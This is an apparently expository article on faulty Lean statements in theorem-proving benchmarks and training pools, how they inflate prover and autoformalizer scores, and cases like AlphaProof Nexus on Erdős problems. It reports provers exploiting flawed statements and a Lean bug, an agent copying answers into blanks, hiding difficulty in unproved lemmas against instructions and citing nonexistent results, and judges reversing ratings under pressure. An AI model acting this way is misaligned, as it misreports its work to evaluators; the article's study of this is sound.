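In one of the unprovable statements, the cube root of a real number r and the reciprocal of that root add up to 3, and the task is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. For a negative number, Mathlib's real power function gives half the cube root of the absolute value instead of the usual cube root, so some negative r satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion. Kimina-Prover solved the problem after Ospanov's team corrected the statement.

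The simplified statements differ in how much they change the problem. In a competition problem from 2000 about the maximum of an expression, the Lean version requires only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it ever reaches 112, so part of the problem is lost. In a problem from 1990, the Lean version adds three assumptions that certain denominators aren't zero, which saves the prover a few steps. A third problem is to find the distance between the two points where a parabola meets a line. The original Lean version describes the points by four real numbers that satisfy the right equations. Ospanov and colleagues class this as excessive simplification and replace it with sets of points in a Euclidean plane, though the original Lean version arguably states the same mathematics in a more convenient form.

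Other annotators were stricter about some things and more lenient about others. For *ReForm* (2025), a paper about autoformalization, six senior PhD-level researchers who work with Lean judged 859 pairs of English and Lean statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. They marked a Lean statement as incorrect if it included an answer that the English problem did not give. When *Fyan* (2026) reused the collection, 835 pairs were eligible, and the experts had labelled at least 150 of them (18%) inconsistent.

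To check meaning in their ProofGate audit, Yang and colleagues compared the English and Lean texts with SBERT, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They used no human judges for this part. The comparison flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items in the miniF2F test set, within 1.2 percentage points of the rate from *ReForm*'s experts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods may have flagged different items. Text comparison is also badly suited to the errors that matter most here, such as the faulty exponent in mathd_algebra_275, which looks almost exactly like the correct one.

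If the 15.2% applies to the 217 solved problems, it amounts to 33 of them. Subtracting all 33 would lower DeepSeek's score from 88.9% to 75.4%. This assumes that every flagged statement was wrong and that the prover would have failed on every corrected version, and the audit supports neither assumption.

ProofNet, the collection of textbook exercises, also has a high error rate. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of its 371 entries, or 32%. The corrected version is known as ProofNet#. In each of three rounds, the correctors read every statement, searched automatically for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the current version. They then read the prover's proofs to see whether any exploited a flaw they had missed. This last check can reveal only flaws that the prover uses.

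Ammanamanchi and colleagues conducted the broadest audit. Their checkers produced 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks and their variants. Many findings are only warnings, so the total is not a count of wrong statements, but 398 came with a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample or a derivation of a contradiction. Their tests on corrected subsets confirm that defects can raise or lower a prover's score.

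### Five provers on corrected statements

Ospanov and colleagues measured the net effect by running five provers on the original miniF2F and on two corrected versions, with 32 attempts per problem. For the "simplified" version, v2s, they corrected the English text and made the Lean statements match it. They also wrote a Lean proof for every problem, so all of them can be solved.

All five provers scored lower on this version. The table gives the results for the 244 test problems, calculated from the paper's percentages and its results for each group of faulty statements.

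| Prover | Solved, original | Solved, corrected | Change on 13 unprovable | Change on 40 simplified | Change on 45 excessively simplified | Change on other 146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 122 | 100 | +4 | −6 | −11 | −9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 142 | 118 | +4 | −6 | −20 | −2 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 159 | 144 | +5 | −6 | −9 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 179 | 166 | +5 | −7 | −10 | −1 |
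| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 200 | 181 | +8 | −4 | −6 | −17 |

After the corrections, each prover solved 13 to 24 fewer problems, a drop of 5 to 10 percentage points. The ranking of the five provers stayed the same. Errors that made problems unprovable had hidden some real ability, since each prover solved 4 to 8 of the 13 repaired statements. But these gains were smaller than the losses on statements that had been too easy.

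Goedel-Prover-V2 lost 19 problems on the test half of miniF2F, but the three faulty groups account for a net loss of only 2. On the validation half, they account for its entire loss of 14. The gap on the test half may be partly due to other edits, since Ospanov's team changed over 300 statements in total, compared with 185 in these groups, and even a harmless rewording can affect a prover. Chance also plays some role when a prover has only 32 attempts. Neither seems likely to produce a gap this large on one half and none on the other, so I'd treat this prover's test result with caution.

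Three of the provers ran in Lean 4.9.0. One of them, the small DeepSeek model, had exploited a bug in that release, so some of its accepted proofs may be invalid on either version of the benchmark.

The lower scores also don't show that training taught any of these provers to look for flaws. A prover given three unnecessary assumptions will use them, and one asked only for an upper bound will prove only that. A prover can do either without noticing that the statement is wrong.

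Correcting the excessively simplified statements in miniF2F lowered all five provers' success rates more on the validation half than on the test half, probably because of which problems became much harder, not what the provers had seen in training. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 fell from 72% to 19% on the validation half and from 47% to 22% on the test half. Practice on the faulty versions could produce this pattern, and according to Yousefzadeh and Cao, the prover's developers say they trained it on the validation half. But on the mildly simplified statements, all five provers lost more on the test half.

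### Removing or repairing the faulty items

There are two ways to correct a score. The simpler one is to remove the faulty items. If a prover solves S of N problems, and V of its solved problems are among the U faulty ones, its corrected score is:

(S − V) / (N − U)

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the original test set, this gives (179 − 73) / (244 − 98), or 72.6%. The alternative is to repair the faulty statements and run the prover again. The results are quite different:

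| Prover | Original score | Three faulty groups removed | Statements repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 54.1% | 48.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 82.9% | 74.2% |

Removing the faulty statements, which make up 40% of the test set, changes four of the five scores by less than a point. The too-easy statements raise the scores about as much as the unprovable ones lower them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, for example, solved 74% of the faulty statements and 73% of the rest. The errors in miniF2F seem to hardly matter if you look only at the middle column.

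But removal also takes out many problems that were hard before someone simplified them. Repair brings them closer to their intended difficulty, so the score is closer to what readers expect miniF2F to measure. However, repair can overstate the inflation when the new version is harder for reasons that have little to do with the mathematics, as with the points on the parabola. The repaired column also includes changes to statements outside the three groups.

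The second corrected version, v2c, is even less suitable for measuring inflation. It restores the original competition tasks, so the prover often has to find the answer as well as prove it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score falls to 64.4% on this version, partly because of the extra task. Leaving the answer blank also allows the copying shortcut described earlier, so someone has to check what the prover fills in. Corrections can introduce new errors too. For a 2021 multiple-choice problem, the competition's options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the new Lean statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem is still provable because the correct answer is 2.

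The choice of which items to inspect can bias the correction. The Kimina-Prover team reported repairing five miniF2F theorems, all of which had been unprovable. Developers naturally find such errors when they study their prover's failures, and fixing them can raise the score but not lower it. PutnamBench's maintainer instead read DeepSeek's successful proofs. His review lowered the score because it found two faulty statements, which made up only 0.3% of the benchmark's problems but 4% of the solved ones. Reading only the successful proofs can't uncover false statements that the prover failed to prove.

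A fair correction would therefore go roughly as follows:

1. People who haven't seen the prover's results check every statement, including those of unsolved problems.
2. They repair the faulty statements and write a proof of each repaired one, to make sure that it is provable.
3. The developers run the prover on both versions with the same number of attempts and the same version of Lean.
4. They report the score on faithful statements, and list the solved but unfaithful ones separately.

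For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a report on the original statements would give 106 solved out of the 146 outside the faulty groups, and would list 73 proofs of simplified statements separately. Those 73 shouldn't all be counted as exploits, because many may contain the intended argument.

Published miniF2F scores don't all use the same version of the benchmark. Harmonic and the Kimina team, for example, each maintained a corrected copy. A difference of a point or two between scores from different copies may be due more to the corrections than to differences between the provers.

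Yousefzadeh and Cao also recommend reporting how long the proofs are and how many theorems Lean's automatic tactics can prove without a language model. They mention a PutnamBench theorem that the tactic `linarith` proves alone. When a supposedly difficult problem has a one-line proof, its formal statement is worth checking, though it may still be correct. Developers don't always notice wrong statements in their own results. According to Yousefzadeh and Cao, a 2024 paper on an earlier DeepSeek prover showcased a proof that derives `False` from a false assumption in the Lean statement of a shortlisted Olympiad problem.

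### When a language model grades the translations

Autoformalizers' scores are also often inflated, which affects how much developers trust their training data. Herald, an autoformalizer, had a reported accuracy of 97% on miniF2F, based on one language model translating each Lean statement back into English and another comparing the result with the original problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao reproduced the 97%, but when they checked the translations by hand, only 67% were correct.

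The gap isn't entirely due to a bad judge. The later experiments by Ospanov and colleagues show how much depends on the number of attempts:

| Autoformalizer and attempts | Language-model judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Herald, 1 attempt | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald, 128 attempts | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina, 1 attempt | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina, 128 attempts | 98.4% | 90.6% |

These results are for the original test set. The judge was stricter than the experts when given a single attempt, but 128 attempts gave it many more chances to accept a wrong translation. If a judge wrongly accepts just 3% of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 bad translations. The experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, and a later one may have been correct, so the judge's 97% and the experts' 67% don't measure quite the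 same thing. But a developer who keeps generating translations until the judge approves one also gives it many chances to accept a wrong one.

Ospanov's team also tested complete pipelines, which start from the English problem. They took the first translation that compiled and that experts considered faithful to the English text, then ran a prover on it. With Kimina's autoformalizer and Goedel-Prover-V2, this produced accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems, but the figure fell to 49.2% when the team excluded proofs of excessively simplified problems. On v2s, it fell only from 74.2% to 69.7%. Since the experts had already checked the translations, most of the gap on the original problems probably came from English versions that didn't match the competition problems.

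### Wrong statements in training pools

Wrong statements distort a prover's score when they are in the benchmark and affect what it learns when they are in the training pool. The benchmark and the training pool overlap when developers train on miniF2F's validation half, which has at least 84 simplified statements. But most training pools are far larger than any benchmark, and autoformalizers write most of their statements. Nobody can read millions of statements, so the available estimates of how many are wrong come from smaller tests of the autoformalizers.

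The human checks above imply that about 37% of Herald's first translations that compiled were wrong, and about 9% of Kimina's. Error rates may be higher in a training pool, because miniF2F is a well-known benchmark. Kimina's single-attempt accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5% on the corrected test problems, which led Ospanov's team to suspect that the models had seen the original ones during training. For AlphaProof, the expert panel rejected 40% of the translations of 50 Olympiad problems.

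Tests by Lin and colleagues give a lower limit on the share of wrong statements without relying on anyone's judgment. Across all three open autoformalizers, 46% of the statements had an accepted answer and 5.4% had two, so at least 12% of the provable statements were wrong. Even current language-model judges miss some errors that Lean can expose. Lin's team showed 225 statements with two accepted answers to two strong general models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both models rated 187 of them unfaithful, but both rated 17 faithful and reversed the rating on all 17 only after being told that two answers had passed.

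The share of wrong statements among *proved* ones can be much higher. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examines 314 proved statements that a pipeline produced to check answers to math problems. An automatic test classed 73.6% as correct and nontrivial, but a manual check suggested that only about 43% were faithful. Many of the others expressed a true fact that had little to do with the problem. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

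The 43% is a rough estimate because one person checked only 45 examples, including just six from each of the two largest categories. All six simple arithmetic statements were faithful and none of the six more complicated ones were, but these samples are too small to rule out quite different rates. The pipeline shows how the selection effect described earlier can leave unfaithful statements in the majority, although it wasn't a training pool.

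How much these errors help a prover depends on whether they make statements easier or impossible to prove. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and had a language model alter each one to make it invalid. Eight autoformalizers then translated the original and altered steps, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove or refute every translation. An accurate translation of an invalid step should be false, so if the prover proved a translation of an altered step, the autoformalizer had changed the step's meaning. They call this "silent correction".

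In one altered step, x had to satisfy 3ˣ = 5. Kimina's autoformalizer introduced a flaw by declaring x to be a natural number, although it had made x a real number when translating the original step. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the statement given to the prover had a contradictory hypothesis, which made the invalid conclusion provable.

All four specialized autoformalizers made many silent corrections, in which an invalid step becomes a provable statement. Goedel's was the least likely to turn a valid step into a false statement, but on the three harder problem sets it was the most likely to make a silent correction. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections less often. Bad test items are unlikely to explain the results, because three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective, and human annotators agreed with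 one of those models in 95.9% of 219 cases. A weak prover would only have lowered the number of silent corrections detected.

Training pools contain mostly valid problems, so these rates don't apply to them directly. But some problems in any large collection have wrong answers or missing conditions, and the English versions of miniF2F's problems had both. A specialized autoformalizer may turn such a problem into a sensible theorem, which is useful training material, or into a vacuous one like the example with 3ˣ = 5. The experiment doesn't separate these outcomes, but it suggests that when specialized autoformalizers make errors, they tend to produce provable statements.

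## What happens when strong provers are set on open problems?

Open problems lack two safeguards that competition problems and textbook exercises have. Nobody has a solution to compare with the prover's proof, and a disproof doesn't show that the translation into Lean is wrong. If a prover refutes the Lean version of a textbook exercise, the translator almost certainly made a mistake, because the exercise is true, but an open conjecture may itself be false.

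Provers also rarely solve faithful versions of open problems, so by the selection formula, a large share of the accepted proofs should be proofs of wrong statements. Consistent with this, AlphaProof's regular runs on the Formal Conjectures collection mainly reveal misformalizations. When a prover unexpectedly settles a well-known conjecture, an error in the formal statement is the first explanation to check.

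### Nine of 353 Erdős statements

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online catalog of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Formal Conjectures collection has Lean versions of some of them. In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran a new research agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then available. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* reports the results.

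The user gives the agent a Lean file and marks the parts it may edit. Ten subagents, all running the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, then revise the proof and read Lean's error messages. They can send an unfinished step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or neither. Partial proofs go into a shared pool, where a cheaper model ranks them so the subagents can continue from the more promising ones. SafeVerify, the strict checker that exposed DeepSeek's invalid proof, tests the finished file. The team allowed up to 3,000 working sessions per problem.

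The agent solved 9 of the 353, for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. Without this check, exploitable flaws in just nine of the other 344 statements would have been enough to make half of the accepted proofs worthless. Outsiders could also object, because the team published the proofs and posted them on the Erdős problems site.

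The nine are Lean statements rather than numbered problems, and problems #12 and #741 contribute two each. The answer to the second part of #12 implies the answer to the first. The entries for #138 and #26 are variants of the main problem, and Erdős never posed the variant of #26. After the team shared its proofs of #12, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper would also have worked. None of this casts doubt on the proofs, but it shows that a faithfully stated problem may still be easy.

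Lean did prevent another kind of false success. In a sample of failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. It also relied on "established results" that did not exist. A reader of an informal proof might miss either problem, but in Lean both leave a visible `sorry`.

### What did Erdős mean by density?

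For two of the nine problems, the agent first settled a version that Erdős probably didn't intend. Both problems use the word "density" without specifying which kind.

The natural density of a set of positive integers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. That limit doesn't always exist. For example, the share of numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, and so on) keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 as N grows. This set has no natural density, but it has a lower density of 1/3 and an upper density of 2/3.

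Problem #741(i) starts with a set A for which the sums of two elements of A have positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The first Lean version used natural density, and the agent disproved it. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density. With that change, the agent proved the statement.

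The second theorem guarantees that even the set in the first counterexample can be split into two parts whose sums both have positive upper density. This split can fail under the first Lean version only because the limit doesn't exist for at least one part, so the agent had found a true mathematical fact about limits that don't exist.

In problem #125, A contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B contains the numbers that do so in base 4. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a from A and b from B, have positive density. The agent again found a proof for natural density, and the wording was changed, this time to "lower density". The agent then solved the new version, showing that the lower density is zero.

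The agent's proof is a real mathematical argument. It uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 have a ratio very close to 1 to show that, for any N, there is a larger number M such that the share of sums up to M is at most 0.99 times the share up to N. Repeating this step gives a sequence of ever larger numbers along which the share approaches zero.

Here the amended result is stronger, since a set with lower density zero can't have positive natural density. The first proof was therefore correct, but for a weaker version of the question. The second proof leaves open whether the sums have positive upper density.

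The Lean file for #125 also had a blank for the answer, in the form "*answer* if and only if the lower density is positive". The agent wrote `False` in the blank and proved the resulting theorem. It could in principle have copied the right-hand side into the blank, as Goedel-Prover-V2 did with competition problems. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the current version of the collection states yes-or-no questions directly. The maintainers made this change to support external checking tools, but it also prevents this kind of copying.

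### 492 conjectures that a model translated

People wrote or reviewed the Erdős statements, but for a second test, the DeepMind team had a Gemini-based agent translate conjectures into Lean. These came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), whose entries often include unproved observations. From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini selected 500 that seemed interesting but not famous. Eight dropped out when the team upgraded Lean, which left 492.

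The prover first had to prove "test lemmas" confirming that the formal definition of each sequence produced the correct initial terms. One sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, n} whose average is an integer. It begins 1, 2, 5, 8, so a test lemma might state that the third term is 5. Such tests are good at catching a sum or product that starts at the wrong index, like the faulty product in ProverBench.

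Test lemmas don't check the statement of the conjecture itself. A translator could weaken "infinitely many terms are prime" to "for every n, some term is prime", and every test lemma would still pass. A prover could then prove the weakened statement immediately, because the second term is 2.

The team therefore reviewed the accepted proofs by hand and counted 44 conjectures that were both correctly formalized and previously unproven. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many accepted proofs failed this review. That number would have been one of the best available measurements of how often a strong prover succeeds on wrong statements, provided it excluded proofs rejected only because the conjecture had already been proved.

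Newer models do much better on the same pool. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general language models a minimal set of tools and a budget of $50 per attempt, and they resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures. On a random subset of 100, the best model resolved 44% with $200 per attempt. His evaluation code is built to resist cheating by the models, but it can't correct a wrong formal statement. DeepMind's total of 44 may not be directly comparable with the 147, since it excludes proofs that failed manual review. Adamczewski cautions that the conjectures are of uncertain significance and that most have probably received little attention.

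### Real or complex numbers?

The mathematician Ben Green keeps a well-known list of 100 open problems. Problem 57 is whether two particular spaces of functions on a finite abelian group are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. In a Lean file, the two versions can differ by one symbol, `ℝ` instead of `ℂ`.

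The agent couldn't immediately solve the intended version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. The team then wrote a Lean statement that this counterexample works, and the agent proved it. The DeepMind team says that the agent "helped resolve" the problem, which is a fair description. A message from Green revealed the original mismatch. No automatic check could have found it, because both versions are sensible mathematics.

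### Erdős #124

The most public case came in late November 2025. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave problem #124 to the company's prover, Aristotle, which produced a Lean proof within hours.

The problem is closely related to #125. It concerns sets of distinct integer bases d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for every such set of bases, every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

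In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include d⁰ = 1, and this makes the problem easy. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let M be any number on the list. For a base d, the powers below M add up to (P − 1)/(d − 1), where P is the first power of d that is at least M. Adding up over all the bases gives:

sum of the powers below M ≥ (M − 1) · (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ M − 1

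So no number on the list exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. Brown's criterion then implies that *every* positive integer is a sum of entries on the list. For bases 3 and 4 in problem #125, the fractions add up to only 5/6, so this argument fails.

The version in the original 1996 paper is harder. It excludes 1 and possibly other small powers from the sums, so the list starts too high for the same argument to work. It also requires the bases to have no common factor, since otherwise all the sums would share that factor. The version Aristotle solved, which goes back to two problem collections Erdős published in 1997, has neither condition.

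According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement initially had a separate mistake, an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof didn't use this hypothesis, so the result holds without it.

### How mathematicians replied

Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev responded to the result by posting, "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute" (quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*). Alexeev wrote more cautiously that he believed the Lean theorem was a faithful formalization of a strengthened form of the conjecture on Bloom's site.

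In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, replied that before everyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right. Bloom did so about three hours after the thread began, saying that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But it was the easier of two versions, and the solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

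Bloom thought the problem was at the level of a mathematical competition and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He had copied it onto his site and moved on. He speculated that Erdős might have known the easy solution and written the problem down incorrectly in 1997. As weak evidence against this, he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it. Mindplex also quotes Terence Tao, who said the Lean proof solved a "weaker version" of the problem that existed because Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

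The result didn't keep the status that the first posts suggested. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a different problem, solved by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together, as the first that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own.

### A useful correction or an inflated result?

The provers' behavior is defensible in all of these cases. Each prover received a precise claim and settled it, and nobody had noticed beforehand that the claim differed from the intended one or was easier. Mathematicians could also discuss what the problem meant right away, because Lean had already checked the proof.

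The maintainers of Formal Conjectures deliberately use provers in this way. They sort misformalizations into three levels: the translator made a mistake, the informal text left something out, or the informal text was itself wrong. The underspecified "density" belongs to the second level, and the missing conditions in #124 belong to the third if Bloom's speculation is right. A Lean expert who doesn't know the field would find both of these problems harder to fix than a translation mistake.

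Such corrections also improved Problem #978, which asks whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values that aren't divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Repeated attempts to formalize it led to several new conditions in the informal statement, which also helps people who never use Lean. One condition rules out polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of the same prime, for which the answer is trivially no.

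The opposing view is that a proof of the wrong statement gets credit it hasn't earned. "AI solves a 30-year-old Erdős problem" suggests that experts had tried and failed, and there is no sign that they had for #124. Joseph Myers noted in the chat thread that the label "unsolved" covers problems whose solution is in an old paper, problems nobody has worked on, and problems that are much easier as worded than as intended. He suggested running a prover on the entire Formal Conjectures collection and reporting every success, failure and misformalized statement. The DeepMind study came fairly close to this for the Erdős problems, but its paper names only two of the misformalized ones, #125 and #741(i).

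Both views are right about #124. Alexeev's technical claim held up, and the proof revealed an overlooked difference between two versions of the problem, but the publicity made the result seem bigger than it was. The proof was a statement exploit if the 1996 version counts as the original problem, since it then succeeded because the Lean statement was wrong. If the 1997 version is the original, the Lean statement was essentially faithful and the proof simply solved an easy problem.

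The defense works better for #125, #741(i) and Green's problem, because people corrected each statement before counting the result. They could do this because Bloom and Green were available and knew the problems well. An obscure OEIS conjecture may not have an available expert who knows it that well.

Another safeguard is to have other people write the statement before anyone claims a proof. *Formal Conjectures* gives several examples from 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. Formal proofs checked against the collection's existing statements confirmed these claims. This prevents a developer from choosing a convenient statement afterwards, but the existing statement can still be wrong. The Lean version of #124 came from the same collection and needed a correction.

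### Did the provers learn this in training?

These cases show what a strong search can find with a finished prover, but not that the prover learned in training to look for flaws.

AlphaProof can continue reinforcement learning on variations of the problem it is trying to solve, but the DeepMind team didn't use that mode. The team later tested a much simpler agent on the nine solved statements. In this agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro revised proofs in response to Lean's messages, without AlphaProof or a shared pool. It solved all nine, while AlphaProof alone solved none. So the final successes didn't require a prover trained with checker rewards, though the team doesn't report whether the simpler agent would also have settled the first versions of #125 and #741(i).

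Gemini's training could still have influenced how it approaches a Lean statement, and Aristotle learned from proofs that its own search had found. But neither prover needed a tendency to exploit flaws here. A prover without one would also have tried to settle the natural-density statements, because they look like ordinary open problems. Aristotle's proof of #124 is even slight evidence against a habit of exploiting surplus assumptions, since it doesn't use the one in the statement.

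Using a prover differs from training one mainly in what happens after Lean accepts the proof. When the agent disproved the first version of #741(i), Bloom considered what Erdős had meant, and the statement changed. In a training run like AlphaProof's, the same disproof would have earned a reward and gone into the training data.

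## What reduces the problem during training, and at what cost?

Developers can't ask a mathematician what each of a million problems was supposed to mean, so they rely mostly on automatic checks. Some run before training, some are part of the reward, and some examine a statement after the prover has solved it. All of them use computing time, and many also discard problems that were formalized correctly.

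### Can the hypotheses prove False?

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collected 869,659 competition problems and exercises from the internet and had a 7-billion-parameter model translate them into Lean. The same model then filtered the translations, searched for proofs and learned from the proofs it found.

In the first filter, the model rated each formal statement on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "poor", and the developers dropped the two lowest grades to remove statements that were too simple. They prompted the model to judge whether a statement would interest the Lean community, using criteria such as relevance to current research and innovativeness, but not whether it matched the original problem.

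The second filter targets vacuous statements. It replaces the conclusion with `False` and asks the prover for a proof. One of the rejected translations claimed that θ = 5π/3, and the filter's version of it looks like this:

```lean
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) : False := by
  simpa using h₀ 1
```

The hypothesis `h₀` applies to every complex number, so it implies that 1² = −1. The proof of `False` shows that the hypotheses contradict each other, without anyone having to judge what the problem meant.

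After both filters, 712,073 statements remained. This total counts translations, while the earlier one counts informal problems, so the difference between them isn't the number of rejected statements. Xin and colleagues don't report how many statements each filter removed, but they observed that at least 20% of those that remained were incorrect.

The `False` test can't detect a weakened conclusion, and it can discard faithful theorems. For example, a theorem can state that √2 is irrational by assuming that a rational number x satisfies x² = 2 and concluding `False`. A correct proof of that theorem would make the test reject it. A pipeline could exempt such theorems, but it would then need another way to recognize the vacuous ones.

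The test also depends on how strong the prover is and how many attempts it gets. Suppose the prover has a 1% chance of finding a contradiction in a particular statement on each attempt. A filter that makes 16 attempts will catch the statement only 15% of the time. If training then returns to the statement ten times with 32 attempts each, the prover has a 96% chance of finding the contradiction at least once and earning a reward for it.

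That doesn't explain the contradictory items in ProverBench, which DeepSeek released a year later. The contradiction in the item about the map T takes one line to prove. Perhaps nobody ran this test on the benchmark, or perhaps the prover didn't try to derive a contradiction from an axiom.

Repairing a vacuous statement can be harder than finding it. In another of the paper's examples, the informal problem is to prove that D² = 154, where D is the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix with first row a, b, c. The Lean version includes the hypothesis that the determinant equals D for all nonzero a, b and c, which is impossible because the determinant changes with a. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected theorem in which D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. But if all three are 1, the determinant is 13 and its square is 169, so the corrected theorem is false, probably because the informal problem had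 already lost a condition.

The rating filter is the only one that Xin and colleagues tested on its own. They trained one model on proofs of highly rated statements and another on the same amount of data from poorly rated ones. With 128 attempts per problem, the first model solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems and the second solved 38.1%. The ratings therefore seem useful, but not necessarily because they remove misformalizations. The rating prompt included examples from miniF2F's validation half, so the highly rated statements may have been more similar to the test problems.

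The paper has no such comparison for the `False` test. The developers repeated the whole pipeline with the improved model, and the test score rose from 34.0% to 46.3% over four further rounds. Each round used more data as well as a stronger filter, so this doesn't isolate the filter's effect either.

### Giving false statements a use

Xin and colleagues also ran two proof searches for every statement that survived the filters, one for the statement and one for its negation. They stopped both as soon as either succeeded, to save the computing time that a prover would otherwise waste on false statements. They added the proofs of negations to the training data, and AlphaProof's training data later included such proofs too.

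The paper describes the second search as an attempt to prove "not C" from the same hypotheses, which can miss false statements. For example, to refute the false claim that every real number x > 0 is greater than 1, the search would have to prove that every real number x > 0 is at most 1. That is also false, so neither search could succeed. If the hypotheses are contradictory, both searches can succeed, so a vacuous statement that got past the `False` test could add an exploit to the training data through a proof of either C or "not C".

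A proper refutation needs a counterexample, an object that satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to find counterexamples. The researchers start with a proven theorem and remove one hypothesis. For example, the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd becomes false without the word "prime", and 4 is a counterexample.

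One model proposes the counterexample and another writes the Lean proof. Training uses two rewards:

- The main reward, worth 0.8, requires a proof that some object satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion. Here, 4 is greater than 2 and even.
- The other, worth 0.2, requires a proof that some object violates the hypothesis that was removed. Here, 4 isn't prime. Any real counterexample must have this property, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it.

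Li's team made 575,000 counterexample problems by removing hypotheses from about 322,000 theorems. Some of these problems may have no counterexample because the removed hypothesis wasn't necessary. The trained models solved about 49% of 3,000 held-out validation problems in one attempt, compared with 43% when trained with only the main reward.

A wrong proposal can still earn the reward, because Lean checks only that some object has the required property, which need not be the one the first model proposed. For example, the first model might propose 5, which lacks the property, and the second might then prove the claim with 4. Li and colleagues report that their prover often ignored the proposed counterexample, which made the reward less accurate.

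Li and colleagues also tested the models on about 3,000 machine-translated statements that they classed as unprovable. Within nine attempts, the models refuted 313, and the best existing prover in the comparison refuted 249. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the collection contains inaccuracies, so 313 out of about 3,000 is not a reliable measure of the share of false statements that the models can refute.

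Removing false statements doesn't remove any exploits, but rewarding disproofs can help indirectly by giving the prover more legitimate successes. In the first example of the selection formula, 1,000 attempts produced 80 accepted proofs of wrong statements and 40 of faithful ones. If the prover also refuted 50 false statements, exploitable statements would fall from 67% to 47% of its successes.

Rewarding a prover for refuting bad translations may have a drawback. The prover gets practice at spotting translation errors, which may also help it find contradictory hypotheses. Whether the skill transfers this way is an open question.

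A search for examples could also help screen out vacuous statements. If a model finds an object that satisfies all the hypotheses and Lean confirms it, the statement can't be vacuous. A confirmed example is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove `False` from the hypotheses. But a pipeline that required an example would discard theorems about objects that are hard to construct, and it would still accept statements with weak conclusions. Li and colleagues didn't test this use.

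### How accurate are language-model judges?

Many developers use a language model to check whether a formal translation means the same as the original problem. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the developers of Goedel-Prover among them, and compares three methods of checking on 98 machine translations of Chinese university entrance exam problems. Three experts first labelled the translations independently. They agreed on 80 and settled the other 18 by discussion.

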